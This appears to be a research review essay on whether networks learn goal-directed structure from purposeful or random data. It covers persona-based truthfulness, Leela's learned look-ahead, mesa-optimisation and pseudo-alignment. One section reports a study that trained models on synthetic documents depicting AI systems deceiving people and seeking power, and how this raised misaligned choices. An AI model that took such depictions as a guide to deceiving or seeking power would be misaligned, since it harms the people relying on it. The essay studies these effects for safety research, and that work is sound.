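Suppose the two sets are equally large and have nothing in common, and a document opens with five propositions from the first set. An A-type author always produces such an opening, an O-type author does so once in 32 documents, and a B-type author never does. The author is therefore A-type with probability 32/33, and the next proposition comes from the first set with probability

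$$\frac{32}{33}+\frac{1}{33}\times\frac12=\frac{65}{66}\approx 0.985.$$

Shuffling the propositions among the documents would leave each one as common as before, but would lower this probability to about one half. Andreas did not train a network on a shuffled corpus, so his experiment has no control condition without authors.

Of the documents the network generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author and 33% with a B-type author, while 36% mixed the two sets as only an O-type author would. A linear probe applied at the fifth token identified the author's type 98% of the time. Under the assumptions above, and with one token per proposition, the best possible accuracy is 97.9%, because one in 16 O-type openings uses only one set by chance. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for A-type documents, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

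Each simulated author is a list from which a program draws at random, and has no aims. The network estimated which list was in use, much as the mixed Othello networks estimated which rules applied. By Andreas's rough definition, the list still counts as something like a desire, as did the endpoint of a filtered random walk.

He describes an earlier network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews by real writers. One of its neurons predicted whether a review was favourable with 92% accuracy, and fixing that neuron at a high or low value changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote. This is causal evidence that a network can represent something a writer meant to convey, but the experiment had no comparison corpus.

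### Truthful and untruthful arithmetic

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, kept the form of the text fixed and varied how its authors resembled one another. Their corpora consist of equations such as "A | 3 op 2 = 5", where the first token names the author. Each operator has two rules, one labelled true and the other false. If the true rule is addition and the false rule is subtraction, the answer to 3 op 2 is either 5 or 1. Author $a$ gives the answer

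$$z=\begin{cases}\mathrm{op}^{T}(x,y) & \text{with probability } p_{a,\mathrm{op}}\\ \mathrm{op}^{F}(x,y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In one corpus, two of the four authors used the true rule at least 80% of the time for every operator, and the other two at most 20%. Joshi and colleagues call the habit shared by such a group a *persona*. In the other corpus, each author was truthful about a different set of operators, so no author was reliable in general.

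The researchers trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on each corpus, then fitted a linear probe to predict, just before the answer, whether the transformer would answer truthfully. The probe was trained on half of the operators and tested on the other half. It did better on the test operators when the corpus contained a truthful group. The two corpora may also have differed in how many answers were true. If no two simulated authors were truthful about the same operator in the second corpus, the author usually applied the true rule in at most a quarter of its author-operator pairs, compared with half in the first.

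A second experiment tested generalisation more directly. Authors A, B and C wrote equations with four operators, while D, E, F and G used only the first three. When A and B were always truthful and C was always untruthful, the network favoured the true answer on the fourth operator for G, who had been truthful on the first three, and the false answer for D, who had been untruthful on them.

When A, B and C were each truthful about only two operators, the network showed no such pattern. It even favoured the false answer for G, because the author who most resembled G on the earlier operators used the false rule on the fourth.

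The network seems to compute both answers before outputting one. On the missing operator, probes read the true answer from its activations with 92% to 100% accuracy and the false answer with 79% to 96%. Control probes for the answer to an unrelated operation reached at most 48%. Joshi and colleagues did not test whether editing these activations changed the network's output.

In this world, "true" is just the name given to one of the two rules in each pair. In the corpus with two truthful and two untruthful authors, swapping the names would leave essentially the same design. The network therefore learned which authors behave alike, and the data could not have taught it to value honesty.

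The author tokens also make the task easier than it would be in ordinary text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) studied a one-layer transformer trained on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false, which improved its predictions of what came next. So consistency within a passage can be enough for a network to learn the distinction.

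### Errors with and without a rule

Joshi and colleagues left open whether true answers are easier to learn than false ones. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained transformers on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one corpus and followed a consistent false rule for each type of problem in another.

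He measured the correct solution's share of the total probability the network gave to it and to every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. A network that only copied the frequencies in its corpus would score 50%. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 59.0% against random errors but 48.8% against the consistent false rules. Smaller networks showed no preference for the correct solution in either corpus.

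The usual test, which compares the correct solution with a single wrong one, gave 87.4% for the random errors. That figure is misleading because a network can pass every comparison just by copying frequencies. If a problem has 12 possible errors, such a network gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one about 4%, even though correct and wrong solutions get equal total probability.

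A consistent falsehood therefore usually had no disadvantage. One exception was another corpus, where a single false rule corrupted only the first multiplication and the correct solution received 55.6%. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

### Text about how AI systems behave

Some recent studies apply the same idea to ordinary language by changing what a training corpus contains about one kind of character, the AI system. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They used four corpora. The first was ordinary web text, and the second was filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were the ordinary text with about 1% synthetic documents added, such as news articles and stories. The AI systems in these documents act as their developers intend in one corpus (*aligned*),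 and deceive people, seek power or otherwise act against those intentions in the other (*misaligned*).

They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. The added documents covered scenarios similar to those in the first set of questions but were not written for the second set.

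| Training corpus (Tice and colleagues) | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

The last two rows are the best-matched comparison, because the same language models wrote both sets of documents, with nearly equal numbers for each question. Random choice would give 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence that the model came to favour misaligned actions. The fall to 6% on held-out questions is much stronger evidence that the documents affected its choices.

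Part of the difference remained after the models were later trained as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained with misaligned documents also chose it less often than the model trained on ordinary text, which simple copying does not explain. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once.

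This experiment varies the agents that the text describes. It does not compare agent-generated with non-agentic data, because people wrote most of the text in all four corpora. It is also hard to change the described agents without changing other features of the text. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of AI users affect a model, used the misaligned documents for comparison and cautions that they differ from its own documents in genre and scenario as well as subject.

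In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short reflections into about 10% of the training documents. In each reflection, an assistant character comments on the preceding passage according to a written set of values. Their larger models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. All of them then received the same assistant training, with responses in a matching style.

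On moral dilemmas that the training never targeted, the model trained on these reflections throughout the first stage chose the risky action 18 percentage points less often than a model trained without them. Adding the reflections only near the end gave no such improvement. Tice and colleagues, in contrast, got most of the benefit from documents added late. One possible reason is that their documents described situations like those in the test, whereas Minder and colleagues tested values in unfamiliar situations.

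The voice of the added text also mattered. In smaller models, third-person reflections and plain summaries had little effect on how well the model followed the written values. A description of good conduct may therefore affect a network differently from an example of someone expressing their own values, although this result comes from a single set of training runs.

### Predicting an aim and having one

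All of these results face the objection that inferring an author's aims to predict text is different from having those aims. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that a language model has to predict the world around a writer as well as the writer, because what people write depends on their surroundings. On this view, a reviewer's wish to warn other buyers is a fact that helps predict the review, just as the torn trousers are. Andreas likewise does not regard his toy network as an agent, but he says it can easily be made to act like one of the simulated authors in its training data.

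The reply is that the difference may matter little once someone uses the predictions as actions. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, show that this can produce goal-directed behaviour even if nobody in the training data had a goal. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Players who choose at random win 3/8 of their games. Among their winning games, the share that opens with a diamond is

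$$P(\diamondsuit\mid\text{win})=\frac{\frac12\times\frac14}{\frac12\times\frac14+\frac12\times\frac12}=\frac13.$$

When an ideal predictor of these games chooses the cards, conditioned on a win, it opens with a diamond a third of the time and then always completes the set, so it wins 2/3 of its games. It opens with a heart too often because it predicts the first card as if a random player will choose the other two. Each round of retraining on its own winning games doubles its odds of opening with a diamond, which moves it towards the best strategy.

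Douglas and colleagues found a similar effect in noughts and crosses. They trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games, a corpus that involved no players. Against a random opponent, with a win worth 1 and a draw 0.5, the network averaged 0.57 when it moved first. When they conditioned it on winning, it averaged 0.71, and two rounds of training on its own games raised this to 0.83. A model can therefore learn to play purposefully from games that no purposeful player produced, provided that the data record who won and the model is conditioned on winning.

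That condition limits the reply because the target comes from the request, as it came from the destination token in the Manhattan example. A different request would give the same network a different target, whereas an aim that belonged to the network should persist. Minder and colleagues found some evidence of persistence. When they replaced the special token that normally introduces the assistant, their models' refusals of harmful requests weakened, but the models' choices in the dilemmas barely changed. However, these are still choices between written options, and Tice and colleagues describe their own questions as measuring how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave.

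Simulated agents also differ from real ones in how they treat their own actions. Douglas and colleagues trained a network on records of experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Part of the code changed from game to game, and only the experts knew that part. Because the experts' settings were always right, the network learned to predict that the lock would open once the switches were set, and it still predicted this when the settings were its own guesses. Training on its own attempts, with the failures labelled, reduced the error in these predictions from 1.39 to 0.18, while the network's success rate stayed near 17%. The experts' records contained no failures, so the network could not have learned from them that its guesses might be wrong. This gives some support to Sutton's view that a system has to learn from the results of its own actions.

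## Tests for skill, look-ahead and optimisation inside the network

Researchers tested most of the networks described so far for an internal representation of a map, a board or a set of rules. A few studies have looked instead for things a goal-seeking player would need, such as a representation of future moves or a procedure that searches for better answers. The chess networks in these studies learned from purposeful play, while the best-known case of internal optimisation is in a network trained on data that did not come from a player. None of the main studies repeated its test on a matching network trained on the other kind of data.

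### Estimating a player's skill

Karvonen's chess network predicts the next character in the written record of a game. Strong and weak players choose different moves, so estimating the players' skill should improve its predictions. A chess player's Elo rating is a number calculated from their results, and a player rated 200 above an opponent can expect to score about three quarters of the points in their games.

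Karvonen first trained a linear probe to estimate White's rating from the network's activations in the middle of a game. Its average error was 150 points, but a probe on a network with random weights was off by only 215, because most ratings in the corpus fell between 1,550 and 1,900 and a guess near the middle was usually close. Training made a large difference when he had the probe separate players rated below 1,550 from those above 2,050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the trained 16-layer network and 69.3% of the time on an untrained copy.

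To test whether the network uses this information, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games between strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak ones. He added this "skill vector" to the activations, or subtracted it from them, while the network played 5,000 games against the weakest setting of Stockfish. The table counts a draw as half a win.

| Network and starting position (Karvonen) | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
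|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The last column is weak evidence because almost any disturbance makes a player worse, although more than 98% of the moves stayed legal. The gains are stronger evidence because random damage rarely improves play. They are largest after random openings, and Karvonen found a likely reason when he applied the skill probe to 4,000 games with such openings. The probe classified 99.4% of them as games between weak players. The network could apparently have played much better from these positions, but it was continuing the games as weak players would.

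This is evidence that the network was not trying to win. It played badly because the opening had been bad, whereas a player who wants to win would still play as well as possible from a bad position.

A network trained on uniformly random games would be a poor control for the skill probe, because those games contain no skill to estimate. A better control would be a network trained on games played by random programs that differ in some aimless habit, such as how often they move a pawn. To predict moves well, the network would have to estimate the habit, and researchers could build a vector for it as they did for skill. I expect this would work, since the networks trained on mixed versions of Othello learned to estimate which rules applied. If it did, the skill result would be one more case of a network inferring a hidden fact about whatever produced its data, whether or not that source had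 a goal.

Newer chess networks take the skill level as a setting. *Playing Dumb* (2026) trained probes for 172 chess concepts, such as which side controls a square, at each of 11 skill levels. In one part of the network, probes were 96.0% accurate at the skill level they were trained on and averaged 95.6% at the others. Probes trained at the highest level were 93.2% accurate at the lowest. So when the network imitates a weak player, it keeps nearly all of this information about the position, and it probably plays differently because it uses that information differently.

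*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that Maia-3, a network that imitates human players, uses deeper attention layers at higher skill settings. The paper compares this with evidence that human experts plan further ahead than beginners. The comparison is only suggestive, because a deeper layer is a later stage of computation and need not correspond to a later move in the game.

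### How to test for a future move

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a program that searches through possible continuations. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network takes a board position and assigns a probability to every legal move in a single pass, and it still reaches a rating above 2,600 on Lichess.org.

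Unlike the networks that read lists of moves, Leela receives the board as input, so it doesn't have to reconstruct it. Its 15 layers keep separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so an experimenter can change what the network has stored about one square without changing the rest.

To find positions in which looking ahead matters, Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles that each have a single winning move, and kept about 22,500 that Leela solves but a smaller, weaker version does not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move counting both sides. Without the rook move, the knight move would only lose a piece.

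To find out whether the network's choice of the knight move depends on the rook move, they used *activation patching*. They made a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, that greatly altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. This made it likely that the change mattered for tactical reasons that simple pattern recognition would miss. They ran Leela on the altered board and recorded its activations. Then they ran it on the original board, but replaced the activations for one square at one layer with those from the altered board. If replacing the activations for h4 makes Leela less likely to play the knight to g6, Leela was using information stored at h4.

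The effect of patching a square is measured by the fall in the log odds of the correct move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the move's probability. At the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Among the 61 squares with no obvious role, patching the one with the largest effect in each puzzle lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, which takes 50% down to 37%.

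They also found that one attention head in the twelfth layer often carries information from the third move's destination square to the first move's, which is part of how this information reaches the first move. The head has $64\times64=4{,}096$ attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting only the weight for that pair to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the other 4,095 to zero together.

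Other heads follow how particular pieces move. Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the relevant piece from using the third move's destination, except to connect it with the square the piece came from. In the example, that would hide what a rook on h4 could attack. The intervention lowered the log odds of the best move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. A probe also identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

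This is strong causal evidence that the network's current choice depends on a move it might make later. However, Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play in each puzzle and chose puzzles likely to require look-ahead. They did not test whether the network compares several lines, which would be closer to search.

### Further ahead, and along two lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching their destination squares also affected the first move, though the effect depended strongly on the pattern of captures. Probes found the seventh move's destination more often than probes of a random network did, but not reliably.

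He also examined 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, where Leela gave each opening move a probability of about one half. Patching the destination of the third move in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, as we would expect if the network compares where the lines lead.

This partly bears out a 2019 prediction by Hubinger and colleagues that if simple training could produce a network that plays chess well, the network would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Cruz is more cautious, saying his own results can't settle whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. One reason for doubt is that probes found some information about the opponent's replies, but patching the square of a reply had little direct effect when the square was not also the destination of one of the player's own moves. An ordinary tree search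 depends on the opponent's replies as much as on the player's moves. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may just be obvious.

Cruz proposes testing the network on positions unlike its training data or under slightly altered rules. If the network has learned only which kinds of attack usually succeed, its internal "future moves" should become less accurate in unfamiliar positions, even when the rules are the same.

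### Solutions that later layers discard

A network can represent a winning continuation and still play something else. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's output stage to the activations of earlier layers, which gives the move the network would choose if the later layers contributed nothing. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at an earlier layer, but the network played a different one. Using selection criteria like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these *forgotten puzzles* and 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

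The same signs of look-ahead appeared in these failures. Patching the third move's destination still had an unusually large effect, though smaller on average than in solved puzzles. The probe for the third move reached 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

The final layers seem to favour safe moves. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% required a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. To test this explanation, Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations in a late layer so that the network put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

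The training target does not explain these failures. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so training on these positions would have taught the network the solution. They suspect that the network learned from ordinary positions to play safely, which is usually sensible there, and that it also plays safely in rare positions where this is wrong.

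Their most useful result for the question of goals concerns the network's second output, which estimates who will win. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it gave the player whose turn it was a better chance after the correct move than after the move the network chose. If the network had selected moves by this estimate, it would have played the solution in those puzzles.

The two estimates come from running the network again on the positions *after* each move, so it did not have them when it chose from the original position. The finding is therefore evidence that the network does not accurately make that comparison internally, but it may still favour winning in some other way.

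### What a random-games control would need

Leela's training data come from play that is about as purposeful as chess can be. In the training games, a search program guided by a Leela network chooses every move for both sides. The new network learns to predict who won and how often the search visited each possible move, so its training target contains more information about the search than the moves alone would.

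Jenner and colleagues add that the version they studied learned from searches by an earlier model rather than from its own games. It developed look-ahead without being rewarded for its own moves, which is hard to reconcile with the view that only direct experience of reward produces planning. However, the search program was designed to find winning moves, and its choices passed on the results of earlier training.

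The look-ahead might come from imitating a planner, or it might develop in any network that learns enough about how chess pieces interact. The obvious control is the same network trained on random games instead. Jenner and colleagues compared Leela only with an untrained copy, which shows that training matters but not which data matter. Neither Cruz nor Sandmann and colleagues trained the network on random games, and a literature search found no published study that did.

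An exact copy of Leela's design would be uninformative for this purpose because its output stage removes illegal moves before computing probabilities. A network trained with that filter could predict random play as well as possible by giving every move the same score, without using the board. Finding no look-ahead in it would show only that it had nothing to learn from the moves.

Without the filter, the network would have to learn the rules, one of which requires a little look-ahead because a player may not make a move that lets the opponent capture the king. Heads that follow how pieces move might well appear in this network too, in which case researchers could no longer take them as a sign of purposeful training. But a strong dependence on the best *third* move would be harder to explain by the rules alone.

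Varying the training positions and the targets separately would also help. One network could train on positions from random games with the search program's preferences as its target, and another on positions from Leela's games with all legal moves as equally good targets. Balogh and Jelasity's probability-distribution objective already does something close to the second with human games. If look-ahead appeared only in networks trained on the search program's preferences, regardless of the positions, imitating the program's choices would be the likely cause.

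### Fitting a rule to a single sequence

The study of internal optimisation by von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, starts from data with no player or planner. In the simplest version, each item in a sequence is a list of numbers $s_t$. A program picks a random matrix $W$ and repeatedly applies

$$s_{t+1}=Ws_t+\text{noise}.$$

The network learns to predict the next item by minimising the squared error. Every sequence has a new matrix, so memorising one cannot help with the next, and the network has to infer the rule from the items it has received so far.

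This is close to an extreme case of the toy model by Hubinger and colleagues, in which variety in the environment favours internal optimisation. Here every sequence is new and needs its own predictor, so a general method for fitting predictors is far more useful than any number of stored ones.

A natural method is to find a matrix $\Phi$ that would have predicted the earlier items well. Its total error on them is

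$$L_t(\Phi)=\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\frac12\left\|s_{i+1}-\Phi s_i\right\|^2.$$

*Gradient descent* reduces an error by repeatedly changing the adjustable numbers in the direction that lowers it fastest. If $\Phi$ starts at zero, one step of size $\eta$ gives the prediction

$$\hat s_{t+1}=\eta\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}s_{i+1}\,(s_i\cdot s_t).$$

An attention layer can compute this sum directly. It compares the current item with each earlier item $s_i$, then adds up the items that came right after each $s_i$, weighting each by the result of its comparison. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that this works for *linear* attention, which leaves out the usual step of turning the weights into positive fractions that add up to 1.

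Suppose the hidden rule turns each point a quarter of the way round a circle, without noise. The first three items are

$$s_1=(1,0),\qquad s_2=(0,1),\qquad s_3=(-1,0),$$

so the next should be $(0,-1)$. Let the step size be one half. Comparing the current item, $s_3$, with $s_1$ gives $-1$, and comparing it with $s_2$ gives 0. The prediction is therefore

$$\hat s_4=\tfrac12\bigl[(-1)\,(0,1)+0\,(-1,0)\bigr]=(0,-\tfrac12).$$

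This points in the right direction but is only half as long as it should be. The same step cuts the error on the two known transitions from 1 to 1/4. The network's trained weights stay fixed, and the fitted matrix exists only implicitly, in the activations for this sequence.

A single step of fixed size can't be right for every sequence length. After five items in this example, the same calculation gives the next item exactly. After seven, it gives $(0,-1\tfrac12)$, which is too large in magnitude, because the sum keeps growing as more examples enter it. Training therefore has to produce a compromise step size, and further layers can correct some of the remaining error.

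### What trained networks do

A construction shows that a network can perform gradient descent, but not that training will lead it to do so. In a test close to the theory, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention to predict the next item, giving it each item together with the one before it. The trained weights matched the construction almost exactly, and the loss matched that of one gradient step with a well-chosen step size.

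They also trained a six-layer version, in which they could replace the 3,200 parameters in each attention head with a pattern set by 16 numbers, and the predictions hardly changed. The evidence for an optimisation algorithm is strongest in these simplified networks, because the researchers could compare the weights themselves with the theory.

Ordinary transformers received one item at a time, so they first had to learn to combine each item with its predecessor, which they did in their first attention layer. After that, linear probes decoded the next item more accurately the deeper the layer. As sequences got longer, the error of a seven-layer transformer fell almost exactly as it did for seven steps of a related algorithm, which rescales the inputs before making the final gradient step.

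Matching error curves are weaker evidence than matching weights, since different algorithms can improve at the same rate. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore also replaced individual attention layers with linear copies. For items with enough dimensions, the loss barely changed except when they replaced the first layer, as the theory predicts.

Later work has narrowed the claim. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a one-layer linear transformer learns to perform one step of gradient descent if the distribution of starting items meets a certain condition, but generally does not learn ordinary gradient descent otherwise. Recovering the true distribution requires a stronger condition. A small difference in goal-free data can therefore change which algorithm the same model learns.

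It is also unclear how much of this applies to language. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, accepts that controlled experiments show transformers can optimise internally, but says it is unknown whether training on language leads them to do so. The survey calls for better ways to distinguish internal optimisation from other methods of learning from examples in the input. Von Oswald and colleagues likewise describe their networks as a toy model and say more work is needed outside it.

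A useful missing control is a corpus in which every sequence follows the same matrix. The network could then store that matrix in its weights and would gain little from fitting a new one to each sequence. If the internal algorithm disappeared, that would support the claim that variety produced it. Comparing this corpus with the original would test the effect of variety with no purposeful source behind either one.

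### Reducing an error and pursuing an outcome

Von Oswald and colleagues call the learned procedure a mesa-optimiser, a term from Hubinger and colleagues. Whether it meets the original definition depends on what counts as searching with an explicit objective. The one-layer network computes the result of a gradient step from a fixed formula, without ever calculating the error $L_t$ or comparing two matrices. The deeper networks fit the definition better because they improve an internal solution over several layers.

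Even if both qualify, their objective is only to fit numbers they have already received. Suppose someone connected the network's output to the program, so that an output of $(0,0)$ would make every later item zero and so easy to predict. In the quarter-turn example, the one-step network would still output $(0,-\tfrac12)$, because its calculation doesn't include any effect of its output on later items. A system that pursued low prediction error as an outcome in the world would have a reason to output $(0,0)$.

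Leela's network is closer to pursuing an outcome, because its choice of move depends on what could happen afterwards. But the forgotten puzzles show that a network can combine look-ahead with a habit of playing safe, so finding future moves inside the network does not establish what, if anything, it is trying to achieve.

The networks trained on numerical sequences also show how an internal objective can fail on new data. Von Oswald and colleagues gave them lists of the form $x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2$, where each $y$ depends on the $x$ before it but the next $x$ is independent. The networks had learned to relate every item to the next, so they also applied this to the step from $y_1$ to $x_2$, and their predictions briefly got worse before they improved.

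This resembles what Hubinger and colleagues call *pseudo-alignment*, in which an internal objective matches the training objective on the training data but not elsewhere. In their example, a system trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red might learn to seek red things, and then ignore a blue door. The numerical networks made a comparable mistake even though their training data contained no goal-seeking behaviour, but they fitted a relationship incorrectly rather than seeking the wrong goal.

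Hubinger and colleagues are concerned with systems that push the world in a consistent direction. They assume that search is enough to make a coherent objective likely, but acknowledge that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. In the numerical networks, something like search operates without any preference about the world outside the sequence, so search is apparently not sufficient for the kind of goal they worry about.

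Adding a controller to the same numerical systems would allow a more direct test. The program would become

$$s_{t+1}=Ws_t+u_t+\text{noise},$$

where $u_t$ is a push. In one corpus, a controller would choose the pushes to bring the sequence to a hidden target, and in the other, a program would choose them at random. Researchers could train the same network on each, then let it choose the pushes itself in a system with an unfamiliar matrix. If only the first network brought the sequence to a target, and changed its pushes when someone knocked the sequence off course, its behaviour would depend on the purpose in its training data. Finding and editing its internal target would then show whether it had learned to pursue that target or only to reproduce pushes that suited familiar situations.

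## What the comparisons can and cannot separate

When researchers replace purposeful records with random ones, they usually change several other things too. The table shows what differed in the main comparisons. In cells with two entries, the first is for the agent-generated corpus and the second for the non-agentic one, unless the first column names another pair. "Same" marks what the researchers held fixed.

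| Case | Corpus size | State coverage | Next step | Model size | Prior pretraining | Goal labels | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello (Li and colleagues) | 112,000 / 20 million games | familiar lines / broad | predictable / random | same, 8 layers | same, none | same, none | legal moves, board |
| Manhattan (Vafa and colleagues) | 2.9 or 31 million / 91 million routes | direct / wandering routes | predictable / random | 89 million or 1.5 billion / 1.5 billion parameters | same, none | same, destination | compression, distinction, detours |
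| Chess, smallest pair (Balogh and Jelasity) | same, 500,000 games | familiar lines / broad | predictable / random | same, 86 million | same, none | same, none | legality under attack, board |
| Blocksworld (Emami and colleagues) | same, about 21,900 plans | 500 / up to 1,013 goal states | predictable / random | same, 9 billion | same, text and code | same, goal state | valid actions, goals reached |
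| English / crossing brackets, then English (Hu and colleagues) | same, 500 steps | no world to cover | differs | same, 160 million | same, none | same, none | loss on English, recall, grammar |
| Wikipedia / Markov chain, then control (Wang and colleagues) | 80,000 / 20,000 updates | no shared world | text / nearly random | same, 3 layers | same, none | same, requested reward | control score |
| Aligned / misaligned AI characters (Tice and colleagues) | same, about 550 billion tokens | nearly the same questions | similar | same, 6.9 billion | same, none | same, none | choices in scenarios |
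| Transformer / recurrent network (*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers*) | same | same | same | differs | same, none | same, none | position code |
| Leela, trained / untrained (Jenner and colleagues) | engine games / none | – | – | same, 15 layers | same, none | same, none | effect of future moves |

The chess pair and the Blocksworld study come closest to a clean comparison of purposeful and random data, but their corpora also differ in state coverage and in how predictable the next step is. Both differences follow from the players' purposes. In the chess position with 27 legal moves, a random player leaves a predictor with $\log_2 27\approx4.8$ bits of uncertainty. A player who chose f1b5 four times in five and f1c4 otherwise would leave only 0.7 bits, and only two of the legal moves would appear in the record.

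Purpose affects a network only through the statistics of its training corpus. Filtered random walks and steered walks can give every sequence the same probability, and networks trained on the two would then differ only by chance. Experiments can therefore show which statistics matter, such as which positions players avoid, but they can't separate purpose from all of its statistical effects.

### What changing the data can show

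Suppose a test measures how well a network pursues an outcome in unfamiliar situations, and let $s(D,L)$ be the score after learner $L$ trains on corpus $D$. A two-corpus experiment measures

$$s(D_{\text{agent}},L)-s(D_{\text{random}},L).$$

A large difference in scores shows that the data matter for this learner, but it doesn't show that the learner has no bias. A program that stored every training game and looked up the current position would score zero on new positions, whichever corpus it was trained on. If a transformer scores well after training on expert games, that is partly because of whatever lets it generalise to positions it hasn't seen.

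Linguists have a similar argument, called the poverty of the stimulus. In the version given in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), a child must find the correct rule of grammar among many candidates, but the speech the child hears is too limited and noisy to rule out most of them. Children reliably find the correct rule anyway, so on this argument they must have biases specific to language.

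The last step is weak because a more general bias might be enough. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) sets out a range of positions. At one end, any learner would generalise as people do from the speech children hear. This is clearly false, since a model that uses only the previous word can't learn links between distant words. At the other end, only a learner with a bias towards hierarchical grammar would do so. Ruling out the first position does not establish the last. Similarly, a network that develops goal-directed structure may have a specific bias towards goals, or only a general bias towards short rules that happens to favour them.

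How much a finding reveals about bias also depends on the corpus. Representing what the player wants may be the best way to predict the next move in expert games, so even a learner with no special tendency towards goals could learn to do so. It doesn't help with uniformly random games. If a network gave one of 27 legal moves twice the probability of each of the others, its average loss would rise by about 0.011. Training would therefore push against the preference, and a hidden goal that never affected the output would not reduce the loss.

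Some invented probabilities show how unequal the evidence is. Suppose a biased learner develops goal-directed structure 95% of the time on expert games and an unbiased one 80% of the time. Finding the structure then multiplies the odds that the learner is biased by only $0.95/0.80\approx1.2$. If the rates on random games are 10% and 0.1%, finding the structure multiplies the odds by 100, while failing to find it barely changes them, multiplying them by $0.900/0.999\approx0.9$.

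The calculation for random games applies only if goals don't help to predict the training data. In the Manhattan data, the destination label on each random walk helped to predict the next turn, so the goal compass in the network trained on those walks is weak evidence of a bias towards goals.

### Two corpora and two learners

The numbers in this example are also invented. Researchers train network A on random chess games and network B on expert games, then measure how often each finds an unfamiliar way to win.

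| Invented scores | Random games | Expert games |
|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 10% | 30% |
| Learner B | 20% | 80% |

Expert games add 20 points for A and 60 for B. The average, 40 points, is the *main effect* of the corpus. The main effect of the learner is 30 points, the average of 10 on random games and 50 on expert games. The *interaction* measures how much the effect of the corpus depends on the learner:

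$$(80-20)-(30-10)=40.$$

Expert data has a modest effect on A and a large effect on B, so a laboratory that tested only one of them would report a result that is correct for that learner but not for the other.

The corpus and the learner interact so strongly that the share of the behaviour that comes from the data depends on which we change first. The best network scores 70 points more than the worst, which is A trained on random games. Starting from A, changing the corpus first adds 20 points, and then changing the learner adds 50. Changing the learner first adds 10 points, and then changing the corpus adds 60.

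Whether there is an interaction can also depend on whether gains are measured in points or as ratios. If B had scored 60% after expert games, the interaction would be 20 points. Measured as ratios, there would be no interaction, because expert games would have tripled both learners' scores.

Balogh and Jelasity provide a real example because they trained networks on each of their chess corpora with several training objectives. The table gives the share of games in which a network failed against a random opponent.

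| Training objective | 10 million random games | 16 million human games |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 67.3% | 10.7% |
| Predict all legal possibilities | 87.4% | 91.4% |

Human games reduced failures by 57 points under the first objective but increased them by 4 under the second. Some of this difference probably comes from longer games, since networks became unreliable after move 150, and the corpora also differ in size. Even so, a study that used only one objective would have missed how much the effect of human games depends on the objective.

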